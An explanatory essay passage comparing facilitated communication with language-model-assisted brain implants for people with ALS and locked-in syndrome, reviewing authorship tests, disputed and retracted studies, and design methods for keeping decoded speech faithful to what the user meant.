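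How much credit the students gave depended on how strongly they believed in facilitated communication, not on how many answers they got right. Wegner and colleagues conclude that people infer whether they caused an action, partly from who else could have done it, rather than knowing it directly. A helper who is sure that the child can spell can easily attribute each letter to the child, and the physical contact makes it harder to feel who is moving.

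These experiments show that even an honest helper may be wrong about who is typing. They used yes-or-no questions, so they don't show exactly how helpers write long messages.

### The Rom Houben case

Rom Houben, a Belgian man, was paralysed in a car accident, and for 23 years doctors believed he was in a vegetative state, awake but unaware. In 2006 the neurologist Steven Laureys examined him using modern brain imaging and diagnosed locked-in syndrome. In November 2009, newspapers and television stations around the world reported messages about his years of isolation, which Houben seemed to be typing while a helper supported his hand.

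Laureys at first thought that the typing might be genuine, but ran a further test after other scientists raised doubts. While the helper was out of the room, Laureys's team showed Houben objects or told him words, 15 in all. The helper then returned and supported Houben's hand while he tried to type the answers. All 15 were wrong, and in February 2010 Laureys acknowledged that the messages hadn't come from Houben.

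The test didn't overturn the diagnosis, because Houben could have been conscious and had a great deal to say without having written any of those sentences. The brain scans had made the typing more believable, but evidence that a patient is aware isn't evidence that he wrote a particular message.

### False accusations and false consent

Some messages accused relatives or carers of sexual abuse. Baker estimates that about 8% of the children typed such accusations, and only with a helper's support. Training may have made such accusations more likely, because it taught helpers to expect painful personal disclosures. A helper who suspects abuse can unknowingly type the suspicion and then take the result as confirmation.

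One case involved Betsy Wheaton, a teenager in Maine who couldn't speak. Messages typed with her helper, Janyce Boynton, accused members of Betsy's family of abuse, and the authorities removed her from her home. Boynton agreed to a message-passing test. When she and Betsy were shown different things, the typed answers matched what Boynton had seen. Phil Worden, a lawyer in the case, told Frontline that the result was "so clear and so unmistakable". Boynton stopped using the method and became one of its best-known critics.

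In other cases, a helper has used text typed this way as evidence of consent. Anna Stubblefield, a philosophy professor at Rutgers University in New Jersey, worked as a helper for a man with cerebral palsy who couldn't speak and whom experts had assessed as severely intellectually disabled. In 2011 she told his family that the two of them were in love and had a sexual relationship. Her evidence that he had consented was text typed with her support.

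A jury convicted her of aggravated sexual assault in 2015, and the judge sentenced her to 12 years in prison. An appeals court ordered a new trial in 2017 because the judge had excluded defence evidence about the man's ability to communicate. That ruling concerned the fairness of her trial and didn't establish that the method worked. In 2018 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge and was sentenced to time served.

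The method can also obscure what a person is already communicating. Four of the 11 Finnish children sometimes resisted it by pulling away, spitting or kicking. This resistance was the children's own, unlike the sentences typed on the keyboard. ASHA adds that time spent on the method can delay access to communication aids that people can learn to use independently.

### Are the tests unfair?

Defenders of the method argue that the experiments make users anxious and feel like an accusation, which could cause an autistic person to fail. Biklen also suggested that many users have trouble finding a specific word on command, even if they express themselves well in conversation.

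Anxiety and trouble finding words are real difficulties, and a single failed test wouldn't prove much. But the Finnish researchers accepted approximate answers and tested the children with familiar people in familiar rooms. The children did well in the same setting when the helpers knew the answer. Neither difficulty explains why the wrong answers so often described what the helper had seen.

Jaswal, Wayne and Golino (2020), in *Eye-tracking reveals agency in assisted autistic communication*, object that children who can't speak may fail a message-passing test because they have never learned the skill it requires, which is telling someone something that person doesn't know. Speaking children practise this with adults for years. Children who can't speak miss out on that practice, and when they learn to type with assistance, the lessons usually cover material that the assistant knows.

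This could explain some failures by beginners. It is less convincing for people whose families say they use the method every day to describe their feelings and plans, since that also involves telling listeners things they don't know.

Some disability advocates object on grounds of rights. In July 2018 the Autistic Self Advocacy Network, an organisation run by autistic people, wrote to ASHA about its draft statements in a letter published as "On The Right To Communicate" (ASAN, 2018). A ban could silence anyone who really was communicating through the method. But if the helper is the author, continuing to use the method also denies the disabled person a voice, which is ASHA's view.

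### Letterboards and eye-tracking

Much of the debate is now about methods in which the helper doesn't touch the user. In the Rapid Prompting Method and a similar approach, Spelling to Communicate, the helper holds up an alphabet board and the user points to letters. The helper can't guide the user's hand by holding it, but can still move the board and might give other cues without realising it. ASHA's *Rapid Prompting Method*, a companion to the 2018 statement, treats these methods as closely related to facilitated communication because they also depend on a helper.

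Jaswal and colleagues studied nine autistic young adults who had used a letterboard for at least two and a quarter years. An assistant read them an article, asked 24 questions about it and held the board while they spelled their answers. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where the participants looked.

The participants spelled 83% of words correctly and took a median of just under one second to move from one letter to the next. On average they looked at 71% of the correct letters before pointing to them, typically about half a second ahead. Six of the nine never looked at the assistant while spelling. Like fluent typists, the participants slowed down at the start of a new word and were faster with common pairs of letters, such as "nt", than with rare ones, such as "tn".

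Jaswal and colleagues argue that subtle cues couldn't produce this performance. For each letter, the assistant would have to signal one of 26 options, and the user would have to notice the signal, interpret it and act on it, all within about a second.

The eye movements are good evidence against the simplest form of cueing, in which the assistant moves the board under a passive finger. They also distinguish these users from the Finnish children, none of whom kept their eyes steadily on the keyboard while a helper supported them. *Hidden communicative competence*, an earlier case study of a man who typed with physical support, also reported that he looked ahead to the letters he was about to type. But Saloviita and colleagues point out that he failed message-passing tests and couldn't show that he could read or write independently.

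In *A recent eye-tracking study fails to reveal agency in assisted autistic communication*, Beals (2021) rejects the conclusion that the nine participants had chosen the letters themselves. The most important gap in the evidence is that the assistant knew the article and the questions, so nothing in the answers could show who wrote them. Looking at a letter half a second early shows that the user knew where to point next, but a cue could have come before the look.

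The timing patterns don't show whether the user or the assistant chose the words either. Pauses between words and quick movements between common pairs of letters could come from a fluent speller guiding the user. A user who knows some English also wouldn't need a separate cue for every letter, because the rest of "sunflower" is easy to guess after "sunfl".

A message-passing test could use the same familiar activity. Someone else could read the article to the user while the assistant was out of the room. The assistant, who hadn't seen the text, would then return and hold the board for the usual questions. If the answers contained details from the article that the assistant couldn't have guessed, that would be strong evidence that the user had written them.

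### The dispute in 2026

Letterboard methods drew further attention through *The Telepathy Tapes*, a popular podcast that presented non-speaking autistic people as telepathic on the basis of messages spelled with helpers. In a January 2025 review summarised in Facilitated Communication, Stuart Vyse criticised the podcast's makers for not testing who had written the messages. If the helpers chose the letters, the messages would contain the helpers' own thoughts, and the users would seem to be reading their minds.

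In July 2026, The Star's *The assisted spelling technique* reported that assisted spelling was giving families hope but that scientists were still unconvinced. Facilitated Communication's *The Uniquely Human Podcast discusses FC promotion at Autism Spectrum News* counted 27 articles in favour of such methods in an issue *Autism Spectrum News* published that summer. Supporters have accused ASHA of giving four critics too much influence, and one of those critics responds to the accusation in Facilitated Communication's *On Sinister Groups with Conflicts of Interest and Inadequate Credibility*.

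Supporters and critics of facilitated communication still disagreed about message-passing tests when ASHA's annual convention in Indianapolis ended on 21 November 2026. That month, the critics' website published *Are Kaufer’s Fears Regarding Message-Passing Tests Founded or Pure Falderal?*, a reply to a supporter's worries about the tests.

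## How far does the parallel with facilitated communication hold?

A language model in a speech implant could write a user's words without anyone noticing, much as helpers did in facilitated communication. No published work appears to compare the two at length, so this comparison draws on separate research on each. The parallel is weak for users like T15, whose implant passes the kind of test that facilitated communication failed. It is much stronger for people who have no other way to confirm their words.

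### What the two have in common

Facilitated communication and speech implants both start with a signal that is hard to read. The helper feels slight movements in another person's hand, and the implant's language model receives phoneme probabilities that are often wrong about individual sounds. The helper or the model then uses context to turn the signal into language. The helper knows the person's family and routine and has usually heard the question. T15's language model receives his recent sentences and helps to find the candidate that "makes the most sense in a wider context", as his research team explains in Live Science's *AI and brain implant enables ALS patient to easily converse with family*. Helpers also look for words that make sense, without realising that they are choosing the letters.

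Both facilitators and language models can produce a whole message from very little. In the Finnish tests, facilitators turned the single word "sleeps" into whole sentences. Some systems that convert EEG recordings to text produced fluent text when given random numbers.

In both cases, people can sincerely attribute the words to the patient, because relatives, carers and researchers all hope that the patient can communicate and the words appear in the first person. A language model is less likely to produce an accusation of abuse than a worried helper who suspects the patient's family. But people may trust the model's sentences more, because they can't see anyone guiding the patient's hand.

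### Why the parallel is weak for T15

An implant records the signal behind each sentence. Researchers can put the same recording through a different language model, or through none, and see which words change. Facilitated communication normally leaves no such record, because the user and the facilitator move the same hand. *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication* describes an attempt to use accelerometers, which record movement, to find out who was writing.

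The copy task is also a message-passing test, with the software in the helper's place, because only the user is shown the sentence. Facilitated communication failed such tests almost completely. Card and colleagues found that T15's implant gets nearly every word right when he vocalises, even though it has to produce whole sentences rather than name an object such as a cup.

This result doesn't rule out a larger role for the language model at home. Copy-task sentences are unrelated to each other, so earlier ones give the model little help in predicting the next. In a real conversation, T15's recent sentences may make one candidate much more likely than the others.

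But at home he can read the output and reject it with his eye tracker or head-controlled mouse. Neither device relies on the speech decoder, so a decoding error can't also cause the output to be approved. In facilitated communication, the person's approval usually came through the same helper as the message, as when the participants in Wheeler's 1993 study typed that they agreed to be tested.

### Yes-or-no answers from blood flow

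A person in the complete locked-in state cannot provide that independent check, because they have lost all voluntary movement, including eye movement. They can confirm a message only through the same device that conveyed it.

In *Brain–Computer Interface–Based Communication in the Completely Locked-In State*, Chaudhary, Xia and colleagues (2017) reported that four patients with advanced ALS could answer questions. The patients were completely locked in or close to it, and had no reliable way to communicate. The researchers used functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which shines light through the skull to measure changes in the oxygen carried by blood in the brain.

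In each nine-minute session, a patient heard 20 statements in the recorded voice of a relative or carer. Half were true and half false, such as "You were born in Berlin" and "You were born in Paris". After each statement, the patient thought "ja" or "nein" for 15 seconds. A classifier learned to tell the two answers apart, and in later sessions a computer voice announced which one it had recognised. Three of the patients were then asked open questions, such as "You have back pain", to which only they knew the answer.

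The paper reported that more than 70% of answers were correct, but the averages in its results table leave out the days on which accuracy was no better than chance. Accuracy was better than chance on most days, according to the paper, but even a system that guessed would average above 50% if only its better-than-chance days were counted.

For the open questions, the researchers had four ways to judge an answer:

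- whether it was plausible, such as a report of pain from someone with an open wound
- whether it stayed the same over time
- whether relatives and carers thought it was right
- whether it agreed with the patient's other answers

These checks are weak. The researchers considered an answer fairly certain if the patient gave it seven times out of ten over a long period of questioning. But ten coin tosses give at least seven heads or at least seven tails about 34% of the time. One check for agreement compared "I love to live" with "I rarely feel sad". A happy person would answer yes to both, but a classifier biased towards "yes" would produce the same result. Three patients repeatedly answered yes to questions about their quality of life, and the researchers took this as a sign of a positive attitude to life.

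Spüler (2019), in *Questioning the evidence for BCI-based communication in the complete locked-in state*, reanalysed the published data and found no significant difference between yes and no answers. A new classifier was right 49.4% of the time and did no better than chance on any of the 42 days.

Spüler traced one of the errors to the team averaging over all trials and sessions first, then treating the 20 measurement channels as independent. The channels recorded very similar signals, so tiny differences looked significant. To demonstrate this, Spüler randomly shuffled the "yes" and "no" labels ten times. The original method found a significant difference every time, although the labels no longer meant anything. Spüler couldn't explain how the team had obtained over 70% accuracy during live sessions, because the paper didn't describe its classifier in enough detail and not all of the data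 were public.

Spüler had also raised the first allegations of misconduct, while working at the same university as the team. The DFG's *Scientific Misconduct* (2019), a statement from Germany's largest research funder, reports that Chaudhary and the senior researcher, Niels Birbaumer, had not filmed all the examinations, although the paper said they had. It also reports that they had left out a lot of data without making this clear. The DFG barred Birbaumer from applying for its grants for five years and Chaudhary for three. It did not rule on whether the method worked. The journal warned in an *Expression of Concern* (2019) that the results might be unreliable, and published a *Retraction* (2019) that December.

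Birbaumer told Scientific American that he stood by the research. He sued the DFG, and the DFG (2022) announced a settlement that would end the sanctions in January 2023. The two sides agreed that the DFG had followed its procedures, but the court made no final finding on the alleged misconduct.

If Spüler is right, the families were finding meaning in random answers. No helper composed sentences, but relatives and carers helped write the questions, judged whether the answers fitted, and reworded a question if the answers became inconsistent. According to the 2017 paper, all four families felt substantial relief and were still using the system. Their relief was no doubt genuine, as it was for many families who used facilitated communication, but it isn't evidence that the patients were answering. *Towards the use of functional near-infrared spectroscopy as an assessment tool*, a 2026 review,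 still describes studies of yes-or-no communication with unresponsive patients as largely experimental.

### Spelling one letter at a time

*Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* (Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence. The patient was a 34-year-old man with ALS who could no longer use an eye tracker. He agreed to the implant while he could still answer with eye movements. His family gave written permission, and a judge visited him before approving the operation. In March 2019, surgeons placed two 64-electrode arrays in areas of his brain that control movement.

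At first the implant picked up no consistent response when the team asked him to attempt or imagine moving his hand, tongue or foot. After 86 days they tried using software to turn the firing rate of a few neurons into a tone, and he learned to raise its pitch for "yes" and lower it for "no". A synthetic voice then read out groups of letters, followed by the letters in the group he had chosen. *Brain Function, Learning, and Role of Feedback in Complete Paralysis* reports that he had to make each selection twice to confirm it.

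When his messages were intelligible, he averaged 1.08 characters a minute. At that speed, "call Maeve tonight" would take about 17 minutes. He used the speller on 107 days and produced intelligible text on 44 of them. He spelled "I love my cool son" and asked for goulash soup, for a louder album by the band Tool and for more frequent use of his eye gel.

As one of two main checks on his control, the team had him match a series of high and low target tones before he spelled. He matched 86.6% of 5,700 tones. The researchers usually let him continue only if he got at least 80% right, which would make the average look better than his usual performance. Luck can't explain the result, though. Someone guessing would reach 80%, or at least 16 of 20 tones, about once in 170 attempts, which is about seven times in the study's 1,176 feedback sessions. He reached 80% before more than 200 spelling sessions.

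The patient may have matched the tones partly by reacting automatically to them, since sounds can activate areas at the front of the brain. The spelling check avoids this problem because no tone indicated the right letter. On his first three days with the speller, he correctly copied his own name, his wife's and his son's. With 30 options for each character, random choices would produce even a four-letter name only about once in 810,000 attempts. The team later relied on the tones alone, so it had few direct tests of his spelling.

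Three of the paper's authors rated whether his messages were intelligible. They accepted misspelled or incomplete words if his family or the experimenter agreed on the meaning. A stricter test would use raters who didn't know him and would mix in strings of random letters. Generous raters might see a word in a few stray letters, but generosity is unlikely to explain a phrase such as "mixer fuer suppen mit fleisch", a request for a blender for soups with meat.

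The Wyss Center in Geneva, which led the study, paid an independent expert, Nick Ramsey, to audit it. He told The Hospitalist (2022) that the data were valid and showed that communication was possible in the complete locked-in state, although the results were "not stunningly good". BrainFacts (2022) reports that the man's spelling later declined and that he mostly answered yes-or-no questions.

The man may not have been completely locked in by the strictest definition, because a later analysis still found slight differences between his eye movements for yes and no. These differences were too inconsistent to use for communication. Jonas Zimmermann, one of the researchers, says in Physics World's *Brain implant allows person with complete paralysis to communicate* that the implant was the man's only way to communicate. His family therefore had no independent way to ask him whether a message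 was right.

| | Facilitated communication | T15's implant | The 2022 patient's implant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible second author | The helper | The language model | People interpreting unclear text |
| Record of the signal | Usually none | Brain recordings | Brain recordings |
| Result when only the user had the answer | 3 of 190 correct in Finland | Over 99% of words correct when vocalising | Three names copied correctly |
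| How the user can reject a message | Physical resistance, or typing with the same helper | Eye tracker, head-controlled mouse | The same implant |

### What would a language model change?

The 2022 patient's messages were very probably his own. Part of the evidence is the stray letters in the published text, where "head always straight" appeared as "kop?f immerlqz gerad". Software that rewrote his messages would have removed them.

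On 63 of the 107 days, nothing he spelled was intelligible, and anyone reading the screen could see that something was wrong. A modern language model could have turned the same letters into fluent German, and readers could not have told on which days his spelling had failed. It could also have used his earlier requests to write new ones about his head position or his soup, and his family would have had good reason to believe them.

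The case for giving such a patient some help from a language model is strong. At one character a minute, even a simple request is exhausting, and on day 183 he himself spelled "turn on word recognition". A list of suggested words, which he could accept or reject with the tone, would save time. But he would be accepting words with the same unreliable signal he uses to spell. If that signal stopped working during a session, the software might record a series of confirmations he never gave.

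A decoder like T15's might not work for such a person, since this man's attempts to move his tongue produced no consistent signal. If it did work, it would have to learn from attempts that nobody could see or hear.

### Is the patient conscious?

A patient who can't respond may also have lost awareness. Séguin, Maby and colleagues (2024) point out in *The challenge of controlling an auditory BCI* that complete paralysis of the eyes prevents doctors from detecting consciousness by ordinary means.

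Gobert, Merida and colleagues (2025), in *Disorder of consciousness rather than complete Locked-In Syndrome*, examined two people at the end stage of ALS. The first could initially follow simple commands but twice failed to control an EEG-based yes-or-no interface. Two months later, the researchers found no sign that he could follow commands, and they never found any such sign in the second patient. Both had shrunken brains with unusually low energy use, and the researchers think that a severe form of ALS-related dementia had probably impaired their consciousness.

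Two people are too few to show how common this is, and the researchers accept that they couldn't prove a lack of awareness. Failing to control the interface is, by itself, weak evidence of unawareness. When the researchers tried a similar interface with other people, three patients who were locked in after brainstem injuries couldn't control it either.

The second patient's results also show how software can seem to work when it doesn't. The classifier did well on the data used to set it up but failed when the researchers asked him questions. They attribute its early success to overfitting, meaning that it had learned accidental features of that data. If a language model had turned the yes-or-no outputs into sentences, the failure would have been harder to see.

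### Users with aphasia or dementia

A person who can move may still be unable to check a message. Someone with aphasia might attempt "fork" when they mean "spoon", then fail to notice the wrong word on the screen. The implant would have decoded the attempt correctly but conveyed the wrong message. A language model might correct the word if the conversation were about soup, but it might also replace an unusual word that the person did mean.

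A copy task also becomes harder to interpret. A failure could come from the decoder, the language model or the person's trouble reading the sentence. Passing shows that the implant can convey a sentence someone else supplied, but not that the person can compose one or judge whether it is right.

Someone with dementia may have similar difficulties, or may accept a suggestion because they have forgotten what they were trying to say. These problems can develop after the operation. Gobert and colleagues estimate that up to 80% of people with ALS have cognitive or behavioural impairments by the end stage, so a user who gave reliable confirmations in the first year may gradually lose the ability to do so.

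Speech-implant trials have mostly selected people with good language abilities, so there is little direct evidence about people with impaired language. MDLinx's *Breakthrough tech translates thoughts to speech* mentions research that combines EEG with language models for people with aphasia after a stroke. That combination deserves particular caution, because the EEG signal is weak and a user with aphasia may find it hard to spot mistakes.

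### When the software has heard the question

SpeakFaster's language model is given the other person's words, so it is comparable to a helper who has heard the question. T15's model apparently does not receive those words.

Suppose a nurse asks, "Would you like tea or coffee?" A system without access to the question has to pick "tea" from 125,000 words, which would take about 17 bits of information if all were equally likely. A system with access to the question may need only one bit to choose between the two drinks. The second system will usually be more accurate, because even a poor brain signal can help it choose, but it could also write "tea, please" with no brain signal at all.

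When T15's software doesn't receive the question he is answering, a fitting answer suggests that the words are his. If the software does receive the question, that is much weaker evidence, because the answer would probably fit anyway. The risk of mistaking the software's words for his is greatest with leading questions, such as "You're comfortable, aren't you?"

### A message-passing test for implants

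Researchers could adapt the tests of facilitated communication to find out whether the user or the language model is supplying the answer. For someone who can hear but not see, it might work like this:

1. The researchers choose 20 familiar sounds, such as a barking dog and a boiling kettle. A computer picks one at random for each trial.
2. The user hears it through headphones. The carers and the software can't hear it, and the implant doesn't record during this step.
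3. A carer asks, "What did you hear?" The language model receives the conversation just as it would at home.
4. The user attempts the answer within a time limit set in advance.
5. The software writes one reply using the conversation and the brain recording, and another using the conversation alone.
6. Judges match each reply to one of the 20 sounds. They don't know the right answer or which replies used the recording.

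In the test, the user hears a bark instead of the word "dog" because an implant that was still recording might decode the spoken word and appear to pass. Kunz and colleagues found that an implant can pick up words its user hears.

In some trials, the carer would read out a misleading hint from a card without knowing whether it was true. These trials serve the same purpose as showing the helper a different picture.

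| Conversation | Brain recording | Reply if it comes from the user | Reply if it comes from the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What did you hear?" | Included | "A dog" | A guess |
| "What did you hear? Was it a kettle?" | Included | "A dog" | Probably "a kettle" |
| "What did you hear? Was it a kettle?" | Left out | – | Probably "a kettle" |

Because the computer picks the sounds at random, replies that ignore the brain signal would be right about once in 20 trials on average, even if the language model makes some replies more likely than others. Four or more correct replies in 20 trials would happen by luck about 2% of the time. A yes-or-no test would need at least 15 correct replies out of 20 for similarly strong evidence.

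Four correct replies out of 20 would show that some information was getting through, but the other 16 would be wrong and probably fluent. Such a system would be too unreliable for medical decisions. The number of correct replies matters, and so does how often a misleading hint changes the answer.

Even a very slow user could take the test. At the 2022 patient's speed, 20 four-letter answers would take about 75 minutes, and he spelled for an average of two hours on days when his text was intelligible. The researchers should include some trials in which everyone knows the answer, to check that the user understands the task. They should also publish every trial, since the DFG found that the 2017 paper had left out data without making this clear.

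Passing the test would be good evidence that the user could hear, remember and answer a question that day. It wouldn't prove that every later sentence was right, especially for someone whose control varies as much as the 2022 patient's did. Like Rom Houben, a user who failed might still be conscious and have plenty to say, even if none of the sentences on the screen were theirs.

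## How can a system keep to what the user meant?

A message-passing test can show that the user is supplying the answers on the day of the test, but it can't stop a later sentence from differing from what the user meant. To reduce that risk, designers can let users check and correct the output, give the language model less influence, or turn brain activity directly into a voice. T15 relies mainly on correction.

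### Correcting the words on the screen

At first, T15 had to repeat a whole sentence if any word in it was wrong. Peracha, Iacobacci and colleagues then designed three correction screens with him over 22 months, and describe them in *A Personalized and Adaptable User Interface for a Speech and Cursor Brain-Computer Interface* (2026).

| Screen | What T15 could do | Time per correction | Sentences fully right afterwards |
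|---|---|---|---|
| First | Choose among five whole sentences | 19 seconds | 40% |
| Second | Choose whole sentences or single words, on separate screens | 34 seconds | 41% |
| Third | Do both on one screen, add or delete words, refresh the suggestions or type | 62 seconds | 59% |

A list of whole sentences often doesn't help, because every sentence in it can contain a mistake. In the paper's illustration, the screen shows "Hello how did you?" and all five suggested sentences are wrong. The user selects "did" and replaces it with "are". T15 used word-by-word correction for 91.2% of the sentences he successfully repaired. Choosing a whole sentence took him 18 seconds, compared with 46 for word-by-word correction, but he mostly did this with sentences about half as long as those he corrected word by word.

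The replacement words come from ModernBERT, a language model that suggests words that fit the rest of the sentence. A rare name may therefore be missing from the suggestions for the same reason the decoder missed it. T15 can instead type the word on an on-screen keyboard. When he did, 76% of the sentences ended up fully correct, compared with 65% when he added or deleted words or asked for new suggestions.

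The third screen may not account for all of the rise to 59%. The group redesigned the correction screens two weeks after it installed the more accurate transformer decoder, so T15 may have had easier mistakes to fix.

Correction also takes a lot of time. About 85,500 of T15's sentences at home were not right at first. Trying to correct them all, at 62 seconds each, would have taken about 1,470 hours, more than a third of the time he had the system on. In the supplement to *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, he says he usually skips only the sentences that obviously have the wrong number of phonemes.

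Even if he doesn't correct a sentence, his rating shows other people, as well as the software, how accurate it is, as Peracha and colleagues point out. A visitor who sees him choose "one word wrong" knows to ask about "i will have this later", although the sentence reads normally. Someone on the phone doesn't see the rating. They hear the sentence in a synthetic voice, which the researchers based on recordings of T15 from before he lost his speech, according to the NIH. A mistake may be more convincing in that voice.

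### Confirming a message without eye control

T15 operates the implant's screen with his eyes, but late-stage ALS can take away eye control. As a backup, he can move a cursor by attempting hand movements, which the implant decodes. A care partner can also click the buttons with an ordinary mouse, which is useful if the eye tracker fails. But a "correct" rating that someone else clicked is weaker evidence of what he meant, for the same reason that a helper's involvement was a problem in facilitated communication.

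The group has adapted the system for T19, a 41-year-old man with ALS who depends on a ventilator and can move only his forehead, eyebrows and eyes. He can't use eye tracking reliably, so Peracha and colleagues gave him a screen on which he selects options by timing. He spells by attempting code words from the NATO alphabet, such as "alpha" for A, as the ventilator lets him breathe out. Spelling is slower than speaking whole words but leaves less for a language model to guess.

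In *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses*, Sankaran and colleagues suggest that users endorse important messages with their most reliable signal, such as an attempted hand movement, a foot movement or an unintelligible sound. An attempted hand movement produces a different pattern of brain activity from speech, so an error in decoding a phoneme shouldn't also trigger a confirmation. But if both signals come from the same electrodes, a loose cable could disrupt both, whereas an eye tracker would keep working.

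When a user's yes-or-no signal is unreliable, asking them to confirm each message twice lets fewer wrong messages through but rejects more right ones. Suppose the signal is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent. With one confirmation, 10% of wrong messages would get through. With two, only 1% would, but the user would have to start again with 19% of the right ones.

Software can also treat a user's confirmation as one more piece of evidence instead of a final decision. In *RSVP Keyboard with inquiry preview*, an EEG speller combined switch presses with the brain signal and a language model. Twenty-four people without disabilities and one with incomplete locked-in syndrome tried it, with mixed results.

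### Giving the user's signal more influence

Increasing λ, the weight on the neural evidence, would have preserved "call Maeve tonight", but in tests on T15's recordings, low weights gave the fewest errors overall. Sankaran and colleagues propose letting users adjust the language model's weight. That makes sense for someone who often uses unusual words and can tolerate more mistakes elsewhere.

Their suggestion of combining several attempts at the same sentence may be better, because it adds evidence instead of amplifying what is already there. In the invented example, the recording favoured "Maeve" by 1.2 points and the language model favoured "me" by 6. At λ = 1, the user would need six attempts if each added 1.2 points. That would be tedious, but two attempts would be enough if the language model favoured "me" by only 2 points. Combining attempts also partly cancels random noise, which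 increasing λ does not.

Some evidence for this comes from recordings made outside the head. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) reports the best weight to give the language model, chosen separately for each number of recordings combined. The best weight fell as the number of recordings rose, then levelled off.

A system could also adjust the language model's weight from moment to moment. *Integrating Language Models into Listened and Imagined Speech Decoding from MEG* (2026) used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, to study 13 trained musicians as they listened to and imagined two poems. Imagined speech gave a weaker signal than listening, and decoding it worked best with more help from the language model. The researchers suggest that future speech implants rely more on context when the brain signal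 is uncertain. This should reduce the average number of errors, but it gives the language model the most influence when the user's signal is weakest. If the message is important and the signal is weak, it would be better to ask the user again.

Personal vocabularies are less risky because they bring the language model's predictions closer to what the user is likely to say. T15's calibration menu has separate settings for personal and random sentences. He can also clear the recent sentences that the language model uses as context, or turn that feature off, which should stop an old mistake from affecting new sentences. No published test appears to measure how much these settings improve his accuracy.

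For bilingual users, the vocabulary can cover both languages. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* describes a 2024 implant trial with 178 English and Spanish words. The system identified the right language 87.5% of the time and had a median word error rate of 25.0%.

### Showing uncertainty, or printing nothing

An implant could underline doubtful words, offer two versions or decline to print a sentence. All of these require a good measure of the software's uncertainty, which current decoders don't provide. *Probabilistic Co-Control in Brain-Computer Interfaces* found that brain-to-text decoders trained with CTC, the method T15's system uses, are systematically overconfident, often giving a high probability to the wrong phoneme.

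Part of the cause is the training method. CTC has to work out when each sound occurred as well as which sound it was, and it settles the timing by making very confident predictions. The researchers instead estimated the timings first and then trained a decoder to classify the sounds. This decoder was just as accurate, and its probabilities were more reliable. An earlier paper, *Prototyping Co-Control Brain–Computer Interfaces Through Brain-to-Text*, used the right answers to alter a decoder's probabilities without changing its top choices. This alone could substantially improve the final text, because the language model had better alternatives to choose from.

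A well-calibrated decoder isn't enough if the software measures confidence after adding the language model's score. In the invented example at λ = 1, "call me tonight" beats "call Maeve tonight" by 4.8 points, or odds of about 120 to 1. A system that underlined only doubtful words would leave "me" unmarked, even though the recording fitted "Maeve" better.

Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Confidence-Ordering Reversal under Contextual Priors in Neural Decoding*, found a similar problem in MEG recordings of people listening to speech. Their software had to pick the right segment of speech from 1,464 candidates. Adding context from earlier segments raised its accuracy from 44% to 59%. They measured confidence as the gap between the two highest combined scores.

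Overall, answers with a bigger gap were more likely to be right, but this didn't hold for some answers that the software had got wrong before it used context. If the right candidate had started in second or third place, a randomly chosen answer that context had corrected had a bigger gap than a randomly chosen uncorrected one about 70% of the time. If the right candidate had started between 21st and 50th, the figure was only 39%, so a bigger gap made the answer less likely to be right. Context can push one wrong candidate far ahead of another while the right one is still well behind both. In nearly half of the remaining errors, the right candidate had started below 20th place.

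To fix this, Zhang and Liu kept the two scores separate and trained software to decide from both when to offer a shortlist and when to offer nothing. It offered a shortlist 74.5% of the time, compared with 56.7% for a system that used only the gap in combined scores. For both systems, 92% of the shortlists contained the right answer.

In *Confidence-Aware Neural Decoding of Overt Speech from EEG*, Kim, Ko and Lee (2025) also allowed a decoder of spoken commands to give no answer.

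| Remedy | Tested with implants? |
|---|---|
| Choosing other sentences or words | Yes, in T15's daily use |
| Changing the weight on the neural evidence | Yes, on stored recordings |
| Training decoders to give more reliable probabilities | Yes, on stored recordings |
| Personal sentences and clearing the context | In T15's system, but with no separate measure of the benefit |
| Declining to answer when the evidence is weak | Tested on EEG and MEG |

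If the software uses the combined score to decide whether to print a sentence, it will reject more sentences with rare names or dialect grammar, because the language model gives them low scores. It would then most often withhold sentences from the people it already serves worst. When the two scores disagree, the software could instead show both "me" and "Maeve" and let the user make a quick choice. But if it did this for every small disagreement, the user would constantly be answering questions, so designers would have to test where to set the threshold.

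### Turning brain activity directly into a voice

Some implants turn brain signals into a voice without producing text first. Wairagkar, Card and colleagues (2025), in *An instantaneous voice-synthesis neuroprosthesis*, decoded a continuous voice from T15's 256 electrodes. He heard it with a delay of less than 10 ms, according to *Full‐Stack Architectures for Intelligent Brain‐Computer Interfaces*. The same review reports that the system largely stayed quiet when he coughed or when people talked nearby, but that nobody had tested it in long-term daily use.

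A voice can carry meaning that text loses. "I didn't say *she* took it" and "I didn't say she *took* it" have the same words but imply different things. Scientific American reports that the system could detect which word T15 was stressing and change the voice's tone to match. He could also sing short melodies.

But the voice was hard to understand. Listeners who wrote down what they heard had a median word error rate of 43.75%, whereas the text system gets more than 99% of words right when T15 vocalises. When listeners only had to match the same voice to one of six sentences, they were right 94.34% of the time, because the six options narrowed down the possible words, much as a language model would.

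A 2019 study, summarised by He and colleagues, shows how strong this effect is. Listeners transcribed synthetic speech decoded from a person who could still talk. Their word error rate was 31% when they chose from 25 words and 53% when they chose from 50.

The voice that UC Davis reported in November 2026 seems easier to understand. The Straits Times gives its delay as 10 ms. Its word intelligibility of 94%, from a reanalysis, is easy to confuse with the 94.34% from 2025, which came from choosing among six sentences. If listeners can make out 94% of the words without being given options, the voice has come much closer to the text system's accuracy. But a reanalysis can improve the sound afterwards, so the 94% doesn't show how much a listener would understand in a live conversation.

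Direct synthesis still involves learned expectations, because a network trained on English speech learns which sounds usually follow each other. But with a delay of 10 ms, it has to produce each sound before the rest of the word arrives, so it can't go back and change "Maeve" to "me" because of the word "tonight". Littlejohn and colleagues' 2025 system, which *Brain-to-Language Decoding* describes, probably relies more on such expectations, because it uses a recurrent neural network transducer, a type of network in which each output depends partly on the earlier ones. It works in 80 ms steps, but the total delay is longer than one step.

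When the signal is weak, a text system tends to produce a normal sentence, while a direct voice is more likely to produce a mumble. A listener who hears a mumble has to guess what the user meant, but knows it is a guess and can ask. With a direct voice, however, the user can't check the words before they are spoken. Sankaran and colleagues point out that someone whose implant speaks immediately can correct a mistake only by saying something else.

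### Keeping the brain's evidence on record

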